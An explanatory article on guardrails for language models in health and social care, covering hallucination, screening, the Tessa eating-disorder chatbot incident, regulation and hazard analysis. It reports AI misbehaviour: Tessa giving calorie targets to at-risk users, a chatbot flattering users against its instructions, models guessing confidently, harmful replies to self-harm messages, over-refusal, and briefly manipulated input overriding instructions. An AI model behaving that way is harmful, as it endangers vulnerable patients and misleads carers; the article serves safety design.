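# Guardrails around language models in medical and social care: what they must do and how they are built

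## How a language model is wrapped in other software

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These models now answer patients' questions, advise families who look after a relative at home, and draft entries for medical and care records. They also make mistakes, some of them dangerous, and no known training method removes them all. Developers therefore surround the model with software that filters incoming messages, stores approved facts, checks outgoing replies, and can pass a conversation to a person. Such a check is commonly called a guardrail.

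### Who uses these systems

The people who use such systems fall into three broad groups, and the groups differ mostly in who is placed to notice an error.

Patients and the public often talk to a chatbot alone. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin-cancer surgery patients who practised dressing a mock wound with help from a simulated voice assistant, operated by a researcher behind the scenes. If such an assistant gives a wrong answer at home, the patient is the only person who can catch it.

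Health professionals use models largely to read and write records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers a platform that searches and summarises patients' charts. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues built a model that translates Japanese reports of suspected drug side effects into English for safety reviewers. A professional who has time can compare the output with the source, but an error that gets into a record reaches everyone who relies on it later.

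The remaining group is people who receive social care and those who look after them. Social care is help with daily living, such as washing, dressing, meals, taking medicines and getting out of the house, for people who need it because of age, disability or illness. Paid care workers provide it in people's own homes and in residential homes, and relatives provide a great deal of it unpaid. Social care is often run separately from medicine. In England, for example, local councils arrange much of it, while the National Health Service runs the hospitals. A care worker or relative may have to deal with a medical question with no clinician nearby and without access to the medical record.

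### Why a fluent answer can be false

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and absorbs grammar, style and a lot of factual material. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions, typically by rewarding the kind of reply that human raters preferred. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the resulting model produces plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts, and that fine-tuning makes it more likely to agree with the user.

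It is partly predictable which facts a language model will get wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tied the error rate to how often a fact appears in the training text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date never appeared in training, a model can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pre-trained model should state false birthdays at least about 20% of the time, even when the training text contains no errors.

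Fine-tuning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

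Thousands of texts explain what a blood thinner is for, but none of them records which tablets a particular woman takes, when she takes them, and with which other drugs. A model without access to her records can still produce a confident sentence about her.

### Why instructions do not settle the matter

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how to behave. Developers write a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that goes into the model ahead of the user's messages, such as to give no doses, stay on the subject, and refer emergencies to the emergency number. This helps, and almost every product relies on it. But the instructions are only text that makes some responses more likely than others. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, conclude that developers can use prompts to request a behaviour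 but not to guarantee it. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Better evidence comes from a deployed system, though it was built for career planning. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot's transcripts with its own system prompt. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. The chatbot mostly followed rules that were easy to check. It kept 72% of replies within a two-sentence limit and used the scripted crisis wording in the handful of turns that called for it. It was much worse at following rules about manner. The prompt warned against being overly agreeable, but the chatbot offered praise or reassurance in 51.7% of its turns. The prompt also asked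 for gently challenging questions, but only 1.2% of turns contained a challenge. An operator would have seen nothing on the screen that revealed either failure. This is a problem for health care, where many instructions concern manner, such as being cautious, not alarming people and not reassuring them too soon.

Adding more rules makes it harder for a model to obey all of them. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 simple, mechanically checkable rules at once. At 80 rules, no model produced a single reply that obeyed all of them. This measure is harsh because one broken rule fails the whole reply, but in a medical conversation that rule may be the one about doses.

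Some errors occur because the model lacks information, even if it follows its instructions. In the wound-dressing study, one patient held up an object and asked, "Is this the tape?", but the assistant had no camera. Bali and colleagues found that 41.9% of the questions needing a response depended on information of this kind, which the written procedure could not supply. They replayed the patients' questions to seven language models, and adding the full procedure and a clinical handout cut the average error rate from 68% to 55%. In a further run on six current models, explicit warnings against the known mistakes reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

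### Guardrails, wrappers and training

Hakim and colleagues remark that "guardrail" has no precise definition in this field and offer a broad one that includes constraints on the model itself. In *Safeguarding large language models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly, as an algorithm that takes in messages or replies and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates a guardrail from the wrapper, and people often confuse the two. A guardrail is a check or constraint outside the language model that can change, block or redirect what goes in or comes out. The wrapper is the whole set of guardrails, knowledge sources and ordinary software around one model.

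Safety training, by contrast, changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests or suggest seeing a doctor, which changes how likely it is to give various replies. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the assurance this provides as statistical, and note that such training can also leave a model refusing harmless requests. A hospital can read and test a guardrail that consists of a written rule about blood thinners, and change it the same day, but it cannot find such a rule by inspecting a trained model.

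A hard guardrail applies a fixed rule and gives a yes-or-no verdict, while a soft guardrail scores how likely an error is, usually to show a person where to look. Hakim and colleagues built both kinds for their side-effect reports. Their hard guardrail compares the drug names in the Japanese original with those in the English version, and stops the report if a name appears in only one of them. One of their soft guardrails scores how uncertain the model was at each word. A hard guardrail can still miss errors. The drug-name check, for example, overlooks slightly misspelled names because it relies on dictionaries.

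The word "guardrail" spread with software toolkits released in 2023, which Dong and colleagues describe. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a developer writes sample user messages and the paths a conversation may take. The software converts each incoming message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the nearest stored samples, and steers the conversation along the matching path. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label messages and replies as safe or unsafe against a list of categories. Guardrails AI checks a reply against a written specification and, if the reply fails, prompts the model to try again.

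These were general-purpose tools, better suited to catching abuse than a wrong drug name. *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) chained two of them together for medical use and added look-ups in drug and research databases, plus a check that every drug named in the reply exists. More recent designs tailor the process to each question. *CareGuardAI* (2026), for instance, sorts a patient's question by category and vulnerability, then generates the reply under instructions chosen to fit.

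### The double-dose message

An invented example shows where each part of the system fits. A home-care company gives families an assistant on their phones. A daughter writes that her mother has taken her morning dose of blood thinner twice, and asks whether her mother should skip tonight's dose.

Blood thinners make clots less likely and bleeding more likely, so wrong advice either to skip a dose or to take it could do harm. The safe course depends on the drug, the amount, the timing and the mother's health. The right outcome is prompt contact with a pharmacist or clinician, who can ask about all of these. The scoring criteria in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that deal with patients, penalize concrete directives about a patient's own medicines, which would include both "skip it" and "take it as normal".

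Between the daughter's message and whatever happens next, a full wrapper has six points of control:

1. Screening runs before the model drafts anything. It should pick out a possible overdose, and if the message also mentions bleeding or collapse, send the daughter straight to the emergency services.
2. Retrieval looks up approved passages, such as the mother's care plan and the company's procedure for medication errors, and gives them to the model to answer from. If the plan does not list the blood thinner, that gap is a reason for more caution.
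3. Conversation control tracks the exchange over several turns. When the daughter writes "just tell me yes or no" four messages later, the assistant should still be directing her to a pharmacist.
4. Checks on the drafted reply run before it reaches her screen. A draft that tells her to skip, take or change a dose should fail, and so should one that leaves out whom to call.
5. The action gate sits between an action the model proposes and its execution. It should block a record entry reading "evening dose withheld", which no clinician has authorised, and could let through a note that the family reported a double dose.
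6. Handover passes the case to a person, with the message and the relevant details attached. The daughter also needs a number to ring in case nobody picks the case up.

Few products have all six, and a mistake at one point carries over to the next. If screening misclassifies the message as a routine question about medication times, retrieval may fetch the timetable.

### Tessa

A chatbot can give harmful advice when the software around it changes and the people responsible for it do not realise. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, learned this in 2023. Since February 2022 its website had offered a chatbot called Tessa for visitors at risk of an eating disorder. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in May 2023 and was given a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie deficit. She sent the charity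 screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours, on 30 May, as Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) recounts.

Researchers had tested an earlier version of the chatbot that gave this advice. University psychologists had built Tessa on a decision tree, with every reply written in advance, and it had been effective in a clinical trial. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), Cass, the company that ran the software, added generative AI to its chatbots later in 2022. Tessa could then compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described the change to Michigan Public as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". He said the charity's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity, which would have refused.

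The original scripts had also failed, in a different way. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed six months of transcripts from more than 2,400 users. One user, asked to name some good things about herself, wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" This reply was a stock phrase, and the researchers used tone detection as part of the repair. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* therefore seems mistaken in treating the exchange as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, on the grounds that it contained an algorithm for detecting the tone of a message. The researchers could make such repairs because Tessa had a finite set of replies, each written by a person. After several months of fixes, a review of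 another 26,305 lines of user comments found only minor errors.

The generative version had no such list. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass's system drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its generated answers, and the weight-loss advice did come with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. But ordinary diet advice that is harmless to many readers is dangerous for the people this website served, and neither safeguard addressed that danger. A check for calorie targets in the drafted reply would probably have caught the advice.

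There had been warnings, including in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots of Tessa urging a user to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass said the text came from the old scripts, but the psychologist who had helped lead Tessa's design denied that her team wrote it, so the origin of even a fixed sentence was disputed.

Scripted chatbots for eating disorders are still in use, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with one of them. But many people now ask general-purpose chatbots the same questions, and Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) report in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that the answers could be making eating disorders worse.

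## What a guardrail must achieve in medicine and in care

Tessa's safeguards did not account for the danger that ordinary diet advice posed to its users. So before choosing software, a developer has to write down what the system must do for its particular users, clearly enough for a tester to mark a reply as a pass or a fail.

### Eight duties

The duties below cover most of what could go wrong when the daughter asks the home-care assistant about her mother's blood thinner. The tests are invented.

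| Duty | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognise emergencies and escalate, which means passing the case to a person or an emergency service | "She took two tablets and now she's vomiting blood" gets the emergency number in the first line, before any question |
| Stay within an approved scope | A question about contesting a will gets a short refusal and a suggestion of who could help |
| State nothing clinical without support | A tester can trace every clinical statement in the reply to the care plan or an approved guideline |
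| Give no individual dose or diagnosis unless authorised | "Should she skip tonight's tablet?" gets neither yes nor no, but a pharmacist's number and the details to have ready |
| Do not reinforce harmful behaviour | A user who is proud of eating nothing for two days gets no praise and no calorie target |
| Protect private data | A care worker cannot draw out details about a client who is not on their rota |
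| Record why each decision was made | A reviewer can see which rule blocked a reply, which passages the model had, and which versions were running |
| Still give useful help | "Do blood thinners often cause bruising?" gets an answer |

"Unless authorised" allows two exceptions. If the mother's doctor has written in the care plan what to do after a double dose, the company could let the assistant repeat that instruction. A developer can also seek a regulator's approval for software that calculates doses.

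Without the last duty, an assistant that replied "please see a doctor" to every message would pass most of the other tests. Over-refusal means declining or blocking requests that the system could safely have answered, and it has to count as a failure.

### Where the duties conflict

The ban on individual doses conflicts with the duty to help. An assistant that says only "I can't advise on medication" obeys the ban but doesn't help the daughter. In this case the conflict mostly disappears once the specification defines help as telling her whom to ring, how soon, and what the pharmacist will want to know.

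Keeping records can discourage people from talking, and if they tell the system less, it will miss more emergencies. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 65-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment says his assistant warned him that it was recording, "so I don't dare to say everything".

Privacy can also conflict with escalation. Suppose a woman tells the assistant that she is thinking of suicide and doesn't want her son to know, but he is her emergency contact. Software cannot settle that conflict at that moment, so the care provider has to decide beforehand who receives such an alert and record the decision.

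A common rule for such cases is to fail closed, which means taking the more cautious option when the system is unsure, though it isn't always clear which option that is. Withholding a general list of the signs of internal bleeding looks cautious, but it could delay a call for help. Testers therefore need pairs of messages that look alike but require different treatment, such as the one about vomiting blood and the one about bruises.

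### What social care adds

Most clinicians would accept roughly the same answer to many medical questions, but fewer questions in social care have such an answer. For example, a man of 84 who has trouble swallowing may want to go on eating toast for breakfast. A reply that lists only the choking risk is accurate, but it implies that the decision is already settled when it may be his to make. Meng and colleagues use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks.

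In England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives that idea legal force. Carers must presume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. Capacity also depends on the decision. A woman may be able to choose her meals but not manage her savings, so a single software setting that marks a user as "impaired" is too crude.

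People who receive care depend on others, sometimes on the person who harms them. Safeguarding means protecting them from abuse and neglect. A message such as "He keeps my bank card, and if I complain I don't get lunch" contains no symptom, so a screen built to find chest pain would miss it. If the assistant sends its alerts to the family, the alert could go to the abuser. Safeguarding alerts therefore need a contact outside the household.

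The Oxford collaboration's white paper *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (April 2025) defines responsible use as use that supports human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing, and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them. More than 70 people and organisations took part, including people who receive care, care workers, providers and technology suppliers. They started from the purpose of care rather than from a problem, such as staff shortages, that AI might solve.

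A tester can't mark a reply directly against that definition, because independence and wellbeing conflict in the toast example and "unfairly" is a matter of judgement. But a developer can derive tests from it, such as whether a reply to the man's carer mentions asking him what he wants.

Many care workers told the collaboration behind the white paper that they hadn't started using generative AI, often because they were unsure of the policy. Others used ChatGPT or similar tools to write care plans and notes, especially if English was not their first language, and some looked up the symptoms of people in their care. The white paper warns that a model's advice on tasks such as helping someone up after a fall may sound reasonable without describing the safest method, and that a model trained before good practice changed may still recommend the old method. As of April 2025, the Care Quality Commission,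 which inspects care services in England, had published no clear guidance on these uses. One of the collaboration's six calls for action asks UK governments to name a body responsible for closing this gap in guidance.

### How protection feels to the person protected

Meng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how such safeguards affect people with cognitive impairment, meaning lasting problems with memory or reasoning such as those that dementia causes. Their study covers 45 people aged 60 or over, who used medical question-answering assistants, health-management apps, memory-training tools and companion chatbots. The researchers interviewed 31 of them, and for the other 14 they interviewed a caregiver, who was a doctor in seven cases and a relative in seven. From the interviews they drew five mechanisms:

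- Capability constraint limits what the system will say. One man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and the assistant mentioned several possibilities and told him to contact a doctor.
- Human oversight brings in another person. A 60-year-old man tried to change the time of a reminder and found that the app wanted a second person's face to approve it.
- Cognitive engagement keeps the user thinking. When a man couldn't find his medicine, the assistant asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before.
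- Relationship regulation cuts long conversations short and suggests doing something else.
- Risk transparency and control covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings, which relatives often manage.

Cognitive engagement helps a person take part in a decision. The other four mechanisms mainly reduce danger by limiting the system or the user. Almost all the participants with mild impairment complained about the mechanisms. The man with the dizziness trusted the assistant more for not diagnosing him, but he resented being sent to his family over things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman of 66 said that the accessibility features had become barriers, because they split tasks she could do alone into many steps and brought in other people.

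There were almost no complaints among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as success, since these people may have been less able to object, may have got used to the limits, or may have had a caregiver handling the awkward steps for them. The sample is another reason for caution, because the 31 people interviewed directly all had mild or moderate impairment. Everything known about the 11 with severe impairment comes from other people, who often preferred the restrictions.

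The study did not measure harm, so it can't show that any mechanism prevented an injury. It also relies on people's memories of many different products, some of which mixed fixed rules with a language model. Still, the complaints are specific enough to guide design. The approval step for reminders would be less objectionable if it applied only to changes that could cause a missed medicine, and if the man had agreed to it while he was fully able to.

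### Rules in the United Kingdom

UK medical device law applies to any product that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* summarises the central test as whether the product is sufficiently safe for the people it is meant for, under normal conditions of use. Because the law depends on the maker's intention, a chatbot sold as a general-purpose assistant is normally not covered, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

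Products that comply with the law may still get little scrutiny. The health technology outlet HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that the makers of many AI products self-declare them as Class I, the lowest-risk class. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces device law, has also confirmed that some tools that only transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A wrong drug name in such a summary can still end up in the patient's record.

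The clinical risk standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 fill part of this gap. DCB0129 applies to the developer of health software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* expressly includes social care providers among the organisations using such software. Both standards are legally required in England, according to NHS England's guide for developers. The developer and the organisation must each assess the risks, and the developer must also appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents up to date.

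The standards prescribe a process but don't set performance thresholds, such as the share of emergencies a chatbot must recognise. They also hardly apply when a care worker types a client's symptoms into a chatbot on a personal phone, because no organisation has deployed it. The current versions date from 2018. NHS England's consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. HTN reports that one reason for the consultation was that developers now change software in short cycles instead of finishing it before release.

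A day before the consultation closed, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations. The MHRA had set up this independent body a year earlier, and it took evidence from more than 12,000 people. Four of its proposals bear directly on guardrails:

- New models would start under close supervision with a limited authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates.
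- Monitoring would continue for as long as a product is in use, because a single approval can't cover software that changes afterwards.
- Regulators would be able to identify which version of a device is running. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, lists this next to a proposal to regulate software by its function.
- Contracts between makers and healthcare providers would state who is responsible for which risk controls, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden.

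If a comparable rule on version control had applied to Tessa, the charity could have seen that a different kind of software was answering its visitors.

The National Commission's recommendations do not bind developers yet. The Commission had no statutory powers, and although the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026), the legal changes are still to come. The recommendations also centre on medical devices, so they leave companion chatbots and care-planning tools without a medical purpose largely unaffected. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened its own inquiry into the use of note-taking tools in hospitals. Its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) describes them as a technology that is accelerating before anyone fully understands its effect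 on patient safety.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from what the maker intends the software to do. A 2016 federal statute exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so an assistant for patients or families doesn't qualify. The condition is also a reason for tools aimed at doctors to show the passages behind an answer, since a doctor can't review the basis for an answer from a fluent paragraph alone. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the statute but, unlike the statute, doesn't bind developers.

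The FDA had not authorised any mental-health devices that use generative AI by November 2025, when its outside advisers met to discuss what evidence such products should provide. The committee's advice is not binding, and an app that promises "wellness" without claiming to treat an illness may not need authorisation.

Several states have gone further by passing binding laws. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, and it is hard to apply to a general chatbot that is never advertised as therapy. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a published procedure for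 users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and must make clear that the user is talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled. A second Californian law, AB 489, forbids AI products to imply that they hold a health professional's licence. None of these three laws requires a chatbot's medical answers, for example about a blood thinner, to be correct.

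More states have followed in 2026, mostly by requiring disclosure of AI use. *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), by the law and consulting firm Manatt, reports that many states had introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed at the time of writing. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accrediting body for hospitals, and an industry coalition issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI, according to *AI Governance in Health Care* by the law firm Baker Donelson.

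Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must usually check software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The EU's AI Act then classes AI in such devices as high-risk and requires risk management, logging, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

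The AI Act requires much less of a general chatbot. The chatbot's makers must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, and users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could matter for companion products in care. But this ban doesn't cover a chatbot that simply gives a careless answer about medication, and most of the high-risk duties don't apply to it either.

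### Why "no errors" cannot be the specification

A requirement that the assistant make no errors would be simpler, but nobody could confirm that a system met it, since even showing that errors are very rare can take thousands of test cases. It would also treat a misspelt street name and a missed overdose as equally serious. And it could not be applied to the toast example, where there is no agreed answer to compare a reply with.

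Safety engineers use hazard analysis. They list the ways the system could contribute to harm and estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be. They then add controls, estimate again, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

Suppose the home-care company receives 20 double-dose messages a month and, without any checks, the model would answer two of them by telling the family to skip or take the next tablet. The worst credible outcome is death from a bleed or a stroke. A check on drafted replies that catches nine in ten of these answers would cut the number reaching families from two a month to about one every five months. Severity is unchanged, because an answer the check misses is as dangerous as before. Harm is less likely than a wrong answer, since some families will ring the pharmacist anyway and many single mistakes with a tablet do no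 damage.

If the company decides that one such answer every five months is still too many, it could send a fixed, clinician-approved reply to every message that mentions a double dose, instead of letting the model answer. That removes the invented advice, but it works only if the system recognises these messages.

The analysis should also cover the controls, because they create hazards too. The man who wanted to change his reminder may rely on it to know when to take his tablets. If the relative whose face the app requires is away, the reminder stays set to the wrong time and the man may miss a dose.

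The results go into a hazard log. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or dates. The dates are important for language models because a supplier's update can suddenly change the likelihood of every hazard. Cass's "systems upgrade" to Tessa should have prompted a reassessment of every hazard in the log.

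Teams also disagree about the baseline for measuring a guardrail's benefit. Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the NHS standards, reports in *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that the log's headings "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" cause a lot of confusion. If one developer counts the model's safety training as an existing control and another does not, their initial risk scores for the same product will differ, and so will the apparent benefit of the same guardrail.

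The bigger difficulty for social care is that clinical severity scales rank death, injury and psychological trauma. A man who cannot change his own reminder until the device recognises his daughter's face has suffered none of these, so an assessor would log the harm at or near zero while crediting the restriction with reducing risk. Unless the provider counts loss of choice as a harm, each repeat of the analysis will tend to favour more restriction.

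## Screening the incoming message for emergencies, crises and requests out of scope

Screening sorts each incoming message by danger and by subject. If it misses an emergency, the conversation continues as ordinary chat. A false alarm can also do harm by ending a conversation that would have helped.

### Phrase rules, classifiers and routing

The simplest screen is ordinary code that checks each message for listed phrases. If a message contains "vomiting blood", "can't breathe" or "kill myself", the code displays an emergency or crisis number and the model never receives the message. Agrawal (2026), in *Guardrails First*, describes such a layer at Hinge Health, an American digital health company, where code runs first on every turn and alone determines whether to direct someone to emergency help or bring in a clinician. Agrawal argues that a decision that must never be wrong should not be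 left to probability. Deliberately manipulated input can also make a medical chatbot ignore its instructions, so a rule in the system prompt is no substitute for the code.

A fixed rule treats the same message the same way every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. People in distress misspell words and use slang such as "unalive", which a keyword list can miss. A list that contains "drowning" will flag "I'm drowning in work" but can miss "Mum's had her warfarin twice", which describes a double dose of a blood thinner without using an alarming word. Developers can add drug names and patterns such as "double dose", but no list covers every way of describing an emergency.

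Trained classifiers, including guard models such as Llama Guard, fill some of the gaps. They output a label or a score instead of a reply. *Llama Guard* (2023) calls for a list of categories and a written guideline on what to flag in each one. The developer also chooses the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold means fewer misses (dangerous messages that get through) but more false alarms (harmless messages that get flagged).

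A slower second check can remove many of the false alarms. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) run a quick classifier on every message and pass only the flagged ones to a reasoning step, which separates a current risk from a metaphor or an account of the distant past. On a public set of messages from Nvidia, the second check cut false alarms from 10.0% of harmless messages to 1.6%, while the share of real crises caught fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. But it can't catch a crisis that the classifier missed, because it receives only flagged messages.

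Messages that pass the danger check still need sorting by subject. Hinge Health separates clinical questions, technical support, education and exercise recommendations. A model can help classify them, but Agrawal wants code to determine the route for high-stakes subjects, so that a clinical question doesn't end up with technical support. Suppose a son writes, "The pump app shows an error and Dad's had no insulin since last night." This looks like a software fault but may be an emergency, so it is safer to use the clinical route whenever a message fits both. Hinge Health's code also checks the user's identity before allowing access to a member's data.

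### What the user sees

For the home-care assistant, the possible results might look like this:

| Result of screening | Example | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Medical emergency | "She took two tablets and now she's vomiting blood" | The emergency number, with no reply from the model |
| Urgent clinical question | "Mum's had her warfarin twice" | A pharmacist's number and the details to have ready |
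| Distress without immediate danger | "I can't keep doing this, I'm so tired" | A supportive reply, with helpline details beside it |
| Out of scope | "Can I contest Dad's will?" | A short refusal and a suggestion of who could help |
| Nothing found | "Do blood thinners often cause bruising?" | An ordinary answer |

Real products use similar steps. Screening at SonderMind (2026), a mental-health company, has three possible outcomes: no action, crisis resources while the conversation continues, or a fixed message that replaces the model's reply. The second suits someone who discloses a painful history but is in no current danger.

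In the mental-health app Ash, the classifier works separately from the model that replies to the user. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) explains that a confirmed suicide risk brings up a banner with crisis resources and puts the chat under closer monitoring for up to five turns. The model still writes its own reply, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner next to an ordinary response.

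This separation means that the model can still respond appropriately when the classifier misses a risk. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes a set of 800 Ash conversations, of which the classifier had flagged 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 high-risk conversations that it had missed, but the model had responded appropriately in 77 of them. The classifier therefore caught at most 85% of the high-risk conversations in this set. A weaker model would have responded inappropriately in more of the 80.

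### How well crisis detectors work

Published detectors often score above 95%, though mostly on messages that a language model wrote for the purpose. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from Verily, the health technology company that employs most of them. The filter is a language model with detailed clinical instructions. It first checks whether a message shows a crisis, then assigns it to one or more of eight types: suicide, self-harm, psychosis, violence towards others, substance misuse, eating-disorder behaviour, abuse and neglect. Abuse and neglect matter for social care because they cover messages like the one about the withheld bank card.

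On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the filter missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. But the test was fairly easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright and the harmless ones concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. A message such as "I want to kill myself" is much easier to distinguish from a question about a bill than from an expression of grief.

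Nelson and colleagues also tested the filter on 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm portion of Nvidia's data set. It still caught 98.2% of the crises, but the share of harmless messages it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. Ordinary use would produce even more false alarms for each real crisis, because crises are rare.

Other detectors also miss some indirect messages. Mila, a Canadian AI institute, has released an open classifier for suicide prevention. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports nearly perfect results on 1,200 synthetic examples, but the classifier caught only about 89% of the indirect and coded examples in a smaller handmade set. A health chatbot in *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* caught 83% of 104 crisis messages, and its developers attributed the misses to ambiguous signs of distress.

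*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), from the digital health company Sword Health, addresses the harder problem of telling a crisis from ordinary therapeutic talk. It uses only three labels: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others, which includes abuse or neglect of a dependant. The team chose these labels because a clinician's duties differ between them. A threat to another person may oblige a clinician to warn or report, while suicidal thoughts call for a safety plan agreed with the patient. Mentions of past trauma without current risk count as safe, as do metaphorical mentions of harm.

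MindGuard's training data came from about 300 scenarios written with clinical experts. One language model played the patient, another played the therapist, and a third labelled each patient message after reading the whole conversation. In use, MindGuard reads only the conversation so far, but the earlier messages help when risk builds up over many turns.

To test MindGuard, ten psychologists played patients in live chats with a model, and three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of their messages. MindGuard's best AUROC was 0.982, which means it scored a randomly chosen risky message higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 98% of the time. But only about 42 of the messages (3.7%) were risky, so changing a few labels could noticeably change the result.

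The best evidence from real patients is for a kind of software older than language models. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a crisis detector for the chat messages that patients sent to a telehealth company. In live use it caught 98% of the crisis messages, and about two thirds of its alerts were for actual crises. Crisis specialists typically reached a message within 8 to 13 minutes, down from nine hours. Much of that benefit depended on having specialists available to read the alerts.

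### Chatbots without a screening layer

People already turn to general chatbots in a crisis. Of 197 patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic, 121 said they had done so, and 82 of them found it unhelpful, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) measured how language models respond with no guardrails around them. They sent 2,044 messages from public mental-health data sets, without any instructions, to five models from 2024 and 2025, and collected three replies per message from each model. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience had helped to write.

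The share of replies that were harmful ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages understate how often replies to people in crisis were harmful, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the harmful share was 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5-nano stayed below 1.2% in every category. A screen therefore has far fewer harmful replies to prevent when it is placed in front of a safer model.

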